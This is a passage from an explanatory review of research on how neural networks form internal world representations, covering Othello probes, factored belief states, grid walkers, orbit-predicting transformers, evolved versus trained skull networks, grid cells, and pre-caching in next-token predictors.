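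The two games' representations of a square differed mainly where their boards were likely to disagree. Chawla and colleagues traced the difference to the MLP in layer 4, which marks the squares where the boards conflict, and to an attention head and the MLP in layer 5. Of the probability given to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to Classic's moves. Pushing these components towards Classic raised this to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Another attention head from the same layer had no such effect. Since all the networks used the same random seed, it is unclear whether the same components would take on this role in another training run.

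The network did not keep a second board when that board would rarely have improved its predictions. Very few DelFlank games stay legal under Classic rules for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal under both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On sequences legal under both, probes in layer 5 recover the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. This fits the theory of optimal prediction, since treating these sequences as Classic adds almost no prediction error.

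### Five hidden processes in one token

A network may also have to follow several hidden processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues asked whether a network represents these processes separately or as a single combined state.

Take two independent copies of the two-state machine from the theory of hidden Markov models, and suppose that each has just emitted its first "1". The belief in state A is 0.74 for each machine. A factored representation stores these two numbers separately. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations:

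| | Second machine in A | Second machine in B |
|---|---|---|
| First machine in A | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| First machine in B | 0.192 | 0.068 |

The joint representation needs three dimensions, because the four probabilities add up to 1. The factored one needs only two and loses no information, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives every entry in the table.

The difference grows quickly as processes are added. Shai and colleagues combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Three were copies of Mess3, the process with a fractal pattern of beliefs. A joint representation of the predictive vector needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs only 5 × 2 = 10.

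At each step, the five processes each emitted a symbol, and the researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with one of 432 arbitrary tokens. The tokens themselves didn't indicate that they stood for five symbols, so the transformer had to learn this from the sequences.

Accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The theory predicted 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one (fewer than its full 242, because some dimensions vary very little). The network also represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Much of this organisation was already present in the trained network's vectors for individual tokens, before any attention layer.

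The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. But networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Both representations allow equally good predictions here, so the prediction objective alone doesn't determine which one the network learns.

Shai and colleagues then made the factored representation less accurate by replacing some tokens with random ones, without marking which ones. Suppose each token in the two-machine example has a 50% chance of being replaced. A token that stands for "1" from both machines is then equally likely to be genuine, which would make the belief in A 0.74 for each machine, or random, which would leave it at 0.5. The average is 0.62. Multiplying the two machines' beliefs gives a probability of about 0.384 that both are in A, but the correct probability is the average of 0.74²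 and 0.5², or about 0.399. The product is too low because the separate beliefs leave out the fact that the two machines' symbols are either both genuine or both random.

Even so, at every level of noise, the networks first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but gradually added dimensions and recovered the missing information when there was more. Factoring appeared even where it made predictions worse, so it can't have been a requirement of good prediction. Its early appearance is evidence that the learning process favours it.

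The experiment doesn't establish why the networks prefer to factor. One possible reason is that the output layer adds up scores for each token and then exponentiates the sum. This turns the sum into a product, and the probabilities of independent processes also combine by multiplication, so the layer is well suited to combining a separate contribution from each process. Gradient descent may also learn the separate processes first because learning them improves prediction more than learning the correlations between them. Recurrent networks also tended to factor, but larger ones spread their activations over more dimensions, which suggests that the strength of the preference depends on the architecture.

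As in the earlier experiment with Mess3 alone, the probabilities of the next symbol determine each belief, so these results can't show whether a network keeps information that is useful only later.

### Random walks on a grid

That question is easier to study with a walker on a square grid, as in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). The walker starts at (0, 0) and moves left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it must be back at the start after exactly 20 moves, and all such routes are equally likely. The networks received up to the first eight moves and learned to predict the next one.

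The walker's position and the number of moves so far determine the probabilities of all possible futures. The order of the earlier moves is irrelevant. If the walker is at (x, y) with τ moves left, the probability of a move to the right is

¼ · (1 − (x + y)/τ) · (1 − (x − y)/τ)

For example, a walker at (2, 0) with 12 moves left goes right with probability ¼ × (5/6)², or about 0.17, and left with probability ¼ × (7/6)², or about 0.34. Up and down each have a probability of about 0.24.

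The transformers learned a simple way to track the position. An attention head gave nearly equal weight to every earlier move. The vectors for left and right pointed in opposite directions, as did those for up and down, so averaging them gave the walker's average movement per step. After right, right, up and left, for instance, the average is ¼ of a square to the right and ¼ of a square up. The head also averaged a signal that depended only on each move's place in the sequence, and this average encoded how many moves had passed. The two averages together determine the position and the time.

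The MLP then turned this into a prediction. The researchers compared the representations after each stage across three versions of the task, with one possible endpoint, two endpoints, or obstacles on the grid. After the attention layer, the better-trained networks had almost the same representation whichever version they had learned, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1. After the MLP, the representations differed much more, as the probabilities of the next move do between versions.

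At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), obstacles on both sides left the walker with only two moves, up and down, which had the same probabilities in all three places. Knowing which of these positions the walker was in therefore didn't help predict the next token, though the position affected later ones. The transformers' activations still distinguished the three positions after attention.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks of two kinds, LSTMs and GRUs. These networks reached the same optimal loss as the transformers, and linear probes could recover the position, the time and the next-move probabilities from their activations. But position and time accounted for only part of the variation in those activations, compared with 86% to 99% of the variation in the transformers' activations after attention. The recurrent networks mixed the state of the world with other information instead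 of isolating it in a separate stage.

The transformers can look back at earlier moves, so unlike the recurrent networks, they could in principle have dropped the distinction between positions with the same next-move probabilities. They seem to keep it because averaging the moves is an easy way to get the information they need. The need to predict well explains why both kinds of network can track the walker, but the transformer's architecture favours a separate stage for the state of the world.

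### From toy worlds to natural data

The random Othello games covered a wide range of positions, and the network trained on them had no other task. Text is more like the championship games, because people write with a purpose and produce only a small part of what they could. The board was much harder to read from the network trained on championship games, and Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which such a network treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. A network trained on text therefore may not learn a clear world model, even though one trained on random games did.

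In Othello and the grid walks, the moves determine the state exactly, whereas a document rarely determines its author's beliefs or the events it describes. A model of text may have to represent many such uncertain causes at once. Researchers also know what to look for in a toy world, but even there the first Othello probes missed the linear representation because of the labels they used. Nobody has a complete list of labels to try for text.

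Toy worlds let researchers test whether training favours a representation or the network just has no room for an alternative, which is much harder to do in a large language model. If text depended on 100 independent processes with three states each, a factored representation would need 200 dimensions and a joint one about 5 × 10⁴⁷, more than any network could hold. Finding a factored representation would therefore not show that training favoured it. In the experiment with five processes, the network had 480 dimensions, enough for either representation.

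## Experiments that keep the task and change the design

If good performance required a particular internal organisation, all networks that did a task equally well would share it. Researchers can test this by keeping the task the same and changing something else, such as how they encode the input, how much of the past the network can use, or how the network learns. In experiments on planetary orbits, a picture of a skull, and animal navigation, networks with similar performance had very different internal organisation.

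### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

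The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer (continued its training on a small new dataset) to predict the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the transformer's answers for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied to its answers symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a much simpler method that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

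A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the transformer only had to learn how the force depends on distance. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed to recover the law.

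The failure is compatible with excellent prediction, because a network can continue an ellipse without computing any force.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network might have learned. Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's activations.

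One of their test worlds is a line of five squares. A walker starts on square 1, and each token is a move left, a move right or a pause. Once a network has learned to predict these tokens, the researchers invent a new task by giving each square a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of the square where it ends, and record its answers for other sequences. They do this 100 times in all, starting from the original network with new random labels each time.

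If the network generalises according to the walker's position, two sequences that end on the same square should always get the same answer. Two sequences that end on different squares should get different answers about half the time, because the labels are random. Here are the answers of an imaginary network in four such tasks:

| True labels of squares 2 and 3 | "right" (ends on 2) | "right, right, left" (ends on 2) | "right, right" (ends on 3) |
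|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the two sequences that end on square 2 the same answer in three of the four tasks, while a perfect network would do so in all four. When each of these sequences is compared with the one that ends on square 3, only one of the eight pairs of answers differs, instead of the ideal four. This network mostly treats sequences that end on the same square alike, but it hardly distinguishes between squares. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would be perfect on the first and fail the second.

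Vafa and colleagues scale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested five architectures on the line and on Othello, where the state is the whole board. These are the results for two of the architectures:

| Network | Line, same square | Line, different squares | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
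| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

After training, the LSTM and the transformer both always ranked a legal token as most likely on the line, and did so more than 99% of the time in Othello. But the LSTM's generalisations on the line followed the walker's position much more closely than the transformer's did. In Othello, training made both networks more likely to give different boards the same answer.

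The networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.625 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed and 0.458 when their legal moves were the same. All five architectures showed this pattern, both in Othello and on the line, where squares 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, some predicted boards contained wrong discs but had exactly the right legal moves.

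This fits the theory of next-token prediction, which requires a network to separate pasts only if they lead to different next-token probabilities. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding that Othello networks represent the board and use it to choose moves, because a network can do that without relying on the board when it learns something new from 100 examples.

The test may also penalize a network that represents the board well. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two unrelated boards. A network that stores the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same answer, which lowers its second score. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike than other boards, which could explain part of the gap.

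Training on Othello helped a lot on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the missing physics to the design of the orbit experiment and changed three parts of that design.

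They began with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 0.014 times the Earth-sun distance, and given each interval its own token. Each token starts training with a random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring intervals are at first no more alike than those of intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are close together, much as Elman's network had to learn which words were alike.

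The original transformer learned the coordinates only roughly. A linear probe on its token vectors recovered them with an R² of about 0.86. In the space the probe found, the points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't locate a planet precisely will struggle to compute its distance from the sun, and therefore the force. The vectors might contain a better map in a non-linear form, but Liu and colleagues showed that a good linear map is possible with other settings.

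They worked out which settings matter by training small transformers on simple waves. The error of the map approximately followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 tokens, the benefit of more data shrank as the dataset approached 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the number of tokens to 128 improved the map dramatically. But coarse intervals also make predictions less precise.

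The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it has no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain why. During training, the network always receives the true past positions, but when it generates an orbit, its own slightly wrong predictions become its next inputs. The errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this problem by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

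The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, which teaches the network to recover from small errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, at every dataset size. Without noise, the continuous-coordinate networks could do worse when there was a lot of data, as there was in the original experiment.

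The improved network could use the last 100 positions, but linear probes still recovered the forces in Newton's description less accurately than the properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. The R² was about 0.9 for the forces and about 0.998 for the properties of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

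For the third change, they let the network use only the last two positions. Newton's laws make this enough. If Δt is the time between positions, then

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and its current one is (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

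A network that receives only two positions must make this correction in some form to predict well. After this change, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

### Was the physics learned or designed?

Nobody gave the network the inverse-square law, so it must have learned from the data how strongly to bend each path. But the researchers limited it to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. They also gave every sun in their simulations the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied tenfold, and two positions would not have been enough to infer it.

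The prediction objective alone would not have led the networks to represent forces. Networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. The limit on context length was designed. It meant that prediction required information about the force, and it made predictions somewhat less accurate.

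The evidence that the network computes forces comes from linear probes. A linear probe could compute an approximate force even if the network held only the previous, current and next positions, because the formula can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of those three. This can't fully explain the results, because the probes also recovered the size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. Changing the represented force, or fine-tuning the network on forces as Vafa and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

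Engineers can also build in much more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravity using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit networks differed in the information available to them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with the same inputs and practically the same outputs. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the software randomly changed them to produce the next generation. Users could continue in any direction they liked, and one line of images eventually led to a skull.

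A small network draws each image. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each neuron has one activation per pixel, so researchers can view everything the neuron computes as an image.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their neurons have different patterns. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular, with no clear symmetry until the output layer.

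Suppose an early neuron computes a bell curve of x, which has the same value at x and −x. If later neurons depend on x only through this neuron, their output is symmetric, and changing one of their weights changes both sides of the skull together. If separate neurons produce the left and right sides, changing a weight may distort only one side. Kumar and colleagues varied the weights one at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions. They chose which examples to print but published the full set.

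They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also disturbs others. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. Ideally, a network would represent each regularity once and keep independent ones apart.

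Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, because the trained network could be just as orderly but spread its features across many neurons, in which case looking at single neurons would miss the order. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the evolved one usually changed in meaningful ways. The disorder also appeared when they used a standard type of neuron instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture.

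The cause is harder to isolate because the two networks differ in more than the learning algorithm. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. People also chose the parents in the evolved line, and they may have preferred lines of images that kept producing interesting variations, which would favour networks that change in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce finished Picbreeder images. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent.

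The experiment shows that networks with very different internals can behave identically, but it is weaker evidence about large language models. A network trained on a single picture doesn't have to generalise to others and gains little from reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent symmetry once. Gradient descent does sometimes produce organised representations, as in the networks that used one board representation for two versions of Othello or represented five hidden processes separately.

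Kumar and colleagues report a possible sign of fracturing in language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that it could have either one general method of addition or just more separate methods that work.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, states the hypothesis in causal terms, arguing that two representations can match in their observed outputs yet respond differently to interventions. This explains why ordinary performance tests would miss the problem, but it does not show how common the problem is.

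### Do networks that track position grow grid cells?

Neuroscientists have argued for years about a similar question concerning grid cells, which are neurons in rats and other mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Place cells, in another part of the brain, typically fire at one or a few places. Grid cells probably help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements.

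In 2018 two research groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks trained on path integration. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account. Its recurrent network receives an animal's velocity at each step and must output the activity of simulated place cells. Many of the network's units developed a lattice, though it was never trained to produce one. These results seemed to show that path integration leads to grid cells, which would explain why brains have them.

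The type of lattice depended on what the network had to output and on whether its units could have negative activations:

| Activity of each simulated place cell | Can units be negative? | Resulting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | Yes | Square grid |
| Bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition | Yes | Irregular |
| Bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition | No | Hexagonal grid |

Sorscher and colleagues explain these patterns with much the same mathematics that predicts the circle of months. The similarity between the place cells' activity at two locations depends only on the distance between them, so the leading eigenvectors are waves. For a simple bump, the longest waves are the strongest. Adding a ring of inhibition around it weakens the long waves, so that waves of one particular wavelength become the strongest. These waves are about equally strong in every direction, so many combinations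 of them serve the network equally well.

The ban on negative activations favors a hexagonal pattern over a square one, because the hexagonal pattern dips less far below zero. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Adding three waves with crests at 60 degrees to one another gives a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. If we scale both patterns to the same average strength, the lowest points are −2 for the square one and about −1.22 for the hexagonal one.

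### The dispute over grid cells

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the grids came from the researchers' choices, not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, settings and outputs. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though one unit passing the threshold was enough to count a network as a possible success.

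Networks that had to output coordinates or simple bumps did not develop grids. The grids depended on one particular form of the bump with an inhibitory surround. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the code behind several earlier papers used this form, although the papers described a slightly different one. In a dense search of the alternatives that the theory favours, only one run in 1,086 produced better grids than this form, and two repeats of that run with different random seeds failed. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid.

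Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately but the grids disappeared. Real place cells also do not typically have inhibitory surrounds like those in the models.

Sorscher's group published a reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote and answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. According to them, Sorscher's group took the criticism to be about hidden fine-tuning and said that the unified theory already covered the new results. The group also said that grids were robust to the width of the bump, and released code in which simple bumps led to square grids.

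Schaeffer and colleagues answer that they objected to the choice of outputs, not to fine-tuning itself. They found that the grids in the new code depended on a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and on particular learning rates and optimisers. The reply had tested bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, but they found that grids could vanish at other widths between 8 and 20 centimetres, even in networks as large as those in the reply. They also argue that the unified theory is about the outputs rather than path integration, because networks that receive no velocity input can develop grids when trained to reproduce the same outputs.

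Both sides accept that last point. Sorscher and colleagues themselves present a network that forms hexagonal grids without path integration, and their theory explains when grids appear, with an inhibitory surround as a condition. The dispute is mainly over whether this supports the headline claim that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. The results from the 11,000 networks show that this claim is not true in general.

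Path integration does seem to explain why the patterns of different grid cells align. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the theories and find that models without path integration can produce hexagonal patterns but orient them in different directions. In the brain, the grid cells of one group share the same orientation and spacing, and differ only in where their lattices start. This makes path integration easy, because a given step shifts activity from one cell to the same other cell wherever the animal is. Adding path integration to the models aligns their grids in this way.

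Brains also have several such groups with different spacings, which most of the models lack. Dorrell and Whittington attribute this to the models' objectives, many of which keep rewarding a network for separating places it already distinguishes well. If an objective rewards only separating places the network still confuses, the best solution has several groups of grid cells. They conclude that path integration, a suitable code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity can together explain most of the main facts about grid cells. They do not think that sensitivity to settings rules the models out, since the brain might use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem for models that rely on them.

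The effect of the learning method varies. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) replaced the usual training algorithm with one in which each connection learns only from local information, and still obtained grid cells in a network that predicts place-cell activity. But *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) used a different kind of network, which navigated by sight, and reported hexagonal grids only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each training step. Other settings led to four-sided grids.

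Even a network that develops grid cells may not use them to track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments in which networks could still do path integration without their grid cells. Other units, which fire in parallel bands across the floor, seemed to perform it by tracking movement along separate directions. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a network that does path integration without any grid cells, and concludes that the task alone is not enough to produce them.

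Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a general reason why some features are more predictable than others. Finding ripe apples in colour photographs requires some representation of round red objects, but the task does not determine how a system distributes that information over its units. The same distinction applies to the skull, where the target requires a symmetric picture but not symmetric neurons, and to the orbits, which a network can predict from either ellipses or forces. A network that tracks position must likewise represent position somehow, but something besides the task must explain why it does so with hexagons.

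## Experiments that trace a feature to its training signal

Changing a network's task or design can show which choices a feature depends on, but not how training builds it. The origin of a feature is most puzzling when the feature doesn't help predict the next token. Trained transformers often compute such a feature at a position even though leaving it out wouldn't raise the loss there. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) looked for the cause in the gradient, the set of slopes that determines how each weight changes. They split it into three parts and measured how much each part contributed to a feature over a whole training run.

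### Useless now, useful later

A feature is useless for predicting the next token if optimal prediction of that token is possible without it. In Othello games made of random legal moves, a disc's colour is useless in this sense whenever it doesn't affect which moves are legal.

Suppose white is about to move and black holds the corner square A1. The squares next to it, A2 and B1, are empty. On the diagonal, B2 is black and C3 is white. Trapped discs must form an unbroken line, so no white move can involve A1 along its row or column. A white move further down the diagonal could trap only discs between it and C3. White therefore has the same legal moves whether A1 is black or white.

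The colour of A1 can matter one move later. If white plays A2, trapping a black disc on B2 against a white disc on C2, black can trap the disc on A2 by playing A3, but only if A1 is black.

Rofin and colleagues applied this test by flipping one disc at a time and checking whether the legal moves changed. But if either of two discs is enough to make a move legal, the test counts both as useless, even though a good predictor needs information about at least one of them.

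### Three routes for the gradient

The total loss L is the sum of the losses L₁, L₂, … at all positions. Pick one position i and one layer, and let r be the residual stream there. A weight can affect the loss along many paths through the network, and its gradient adds up the contributions of all of them. Rofin and colleagues sort the paths by how they relate to r:

- *Direct learning* uses the paths that pass through r to the prediction at position i.
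- *Pre-caching* uses the paths that pass through r to predictions at later positions, which read from position i through attention. It trains position i to store what later positions will need.
- *Circuit sharing* uses the paths that bypass r. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so training that improves a computation elsewhere also changes what position i computes.

To separate the three, one can compute each gradient a second time while treating r as a constant, which removes every path through r. If L̄ⱼ is the loss at position j with r treated in this way, then

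direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̄ᵢ

pre-cached = sum over all j ≠ i of (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̄ⱼ)

shared = sum over all j of ∇L̄ⱼ

The three lines add up to the full gradient ∇L because all the terms with a bar cancel. Positions before i add nothing to the pre-cached part because they can't read from position i.

A network with a single weight w and two positions can illustrate the split. Position 1 receives the number 1, computes h₁ = w × 1 and outputs it. Position 2 receives the number 2, computes h₂ = w × 2 and outputs h₁ + h₂. The correct outputs are 1 and 5, and the loss at each position is half the squared error. At w = 1, position 1 is exactly right, while position 2 outputs 3, which is 2 too low. These are the three parts of the gradient for h₁:

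| Route | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0 |
| Pre-cached | −2 |
| Shared | −4 |

Training therefore raises w, even though the prediction at position 1 was already perfect. The total loss is lowest at w = 1.6, where position 1 outputs 1.6 instead of 1.

### Preparing for later tokens or reusing what helps now

In 2023, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* pointed out that gradients flow through attention and so train early positions to compute information that is useful at later ones. For example, when a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it immediately starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is".

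*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, a term Rofin and colleagues took from this paper. The other, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features most useful for predicting the next token happen to be the ones that later positions also need.

To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues introduced *myopic training*, which blocks the gradient from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier ones. Later positions can still use the earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts those activations to make them useful later. In the two-position network, this would remove the −2 and keep the −4. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures how much the network gains from pre-caching.

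Wu and colleagues first built a task that is easier to solve by preparing for later positions. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is x. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is for every position to compute its own sin(10x) in the first layer, although its own output doesn't depend on that value. The second layer then only has to add the values from the previous ten positions.

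The ordinary networks computed the sine anyway, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave any given sine a 90% chance of never being used. With the switch on 30% of the time, the losses, adjusted for how often the switch is on, were 0.003 for the ordinary network, 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

English text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch:

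| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Unable to use earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Another network, trained to predict only the next token, used the ordinary network's earlier states and had a loss of 3.26. Preparing for later positions therefore reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the current one only slightly. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that the features they compute to predict the next token also help at later positions.

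In the Pythia models, however, the myopia gap generally grew with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary training before the myopic training began, so the results don't show what a large model would learn if it were myopic from the start. The 2023 post had reported a similar trend for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but informally and without figures.

### Following a feature through training

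The myopia gap is a single number for a whole network, but Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain individual features. They also analysed circuit sharing, which Wu and colleagues had not.

They switch off circuit sharing by using one set of weights before a chosen position and a second set after it. The second set can still read the keys and values the first set produces. In the two-position network, the weight at position 1 would no longer receive the −4. If training is also myopic, nothing that happens after the chosen position can affect the first set of weights.

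Losing pre-caching limits what a network can learn more than losing circuit sharing does. Without pre-caching, a network can learn a feature only by accident if that feature is useless for predicting the next token at every position. A network without circuit sharing still receives the gradients it needs, but what it learns in one set of weights doesn't carry over to the other.

Switching a route off changes the whole network, so Rofin and colleagues also measured the routes in ordinary training. They first train a network and fit a linear probe for the feature, which gives a direction in the activations. They then train the network again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they compare the feature's current value along this direction with its value in the finished network:

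mismatch = ½ (current value − final value)²

Rofin and colleagues define the *influence* of each part of the gradient as the rate at which it reduces or increases the mismatch. They add up the influence over all steps, and a positive total means that a route moved the feature towards its final form. They need a second run because the direction is unknown until the first run ends, and storing every gradient from the first run would take too much disk space.

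The networks were trained with Adam, a method that averages recent gradients and adapts the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues kept a separate average for each of the three routes but used the same step sizes for all of them, so the parts add up to the step the network takes.

The totals are approximate because the method treats each step as a small movement along a straight line. It covers only features that a linear probe can read, and it explains only what changes during training. If the random starting weights already produce part of a feature, the method does not attribute that part to any route. Each analysis needs two complete training runs, so Rofin and colleagues could apply the method only to small networks.

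### Two majority tasks

They began with two tasks in which they knew what a network would have to compute. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, such as

A C B A C B B A C B

In the task called Majority, the next ten tokens repeat the most frequent token so far, which is B here. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed an A, which is C. (If there is a tie, the tokens are drawn from the tied ones.)

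Rofin and colleagues looked for two features during the random half: the most frequent token so far, and whether the preceding token is an A. Both are useless there, since nothing helps to predict a random token. They trained two-layer transformers with each route on or off, ten times each, and recorded the accuracy on the first token of the second half:

| Task | Ordinary | Circuit sharing off | Pre-caching off | Both off |
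|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Linear probes read the useless features least reliably when both routes were off, and restoring either one helped.

Conditioned Majority takes two steps. The first layer marks each token that follows an A, and the second finds the most common marked token. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at its own position, so without pre-caching nothing trains the first step, which is why the myopic networks failed. Majority needs only one step because a position in the second half can count the earlier tokens directly.

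The influence totals partly confirmed this account. In Majority, circuit sharing contributed most to the feature during the random half, while direct learning contributed most at the tenth token, where the prediction first requires the feature. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching built the feature when the two halves had separate weights, but there was no clear pattern with ordinary shared weights. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the networks with shared weights learned a less robust shortcut instead of the two-step method.

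### Useful and useless squares in Othello

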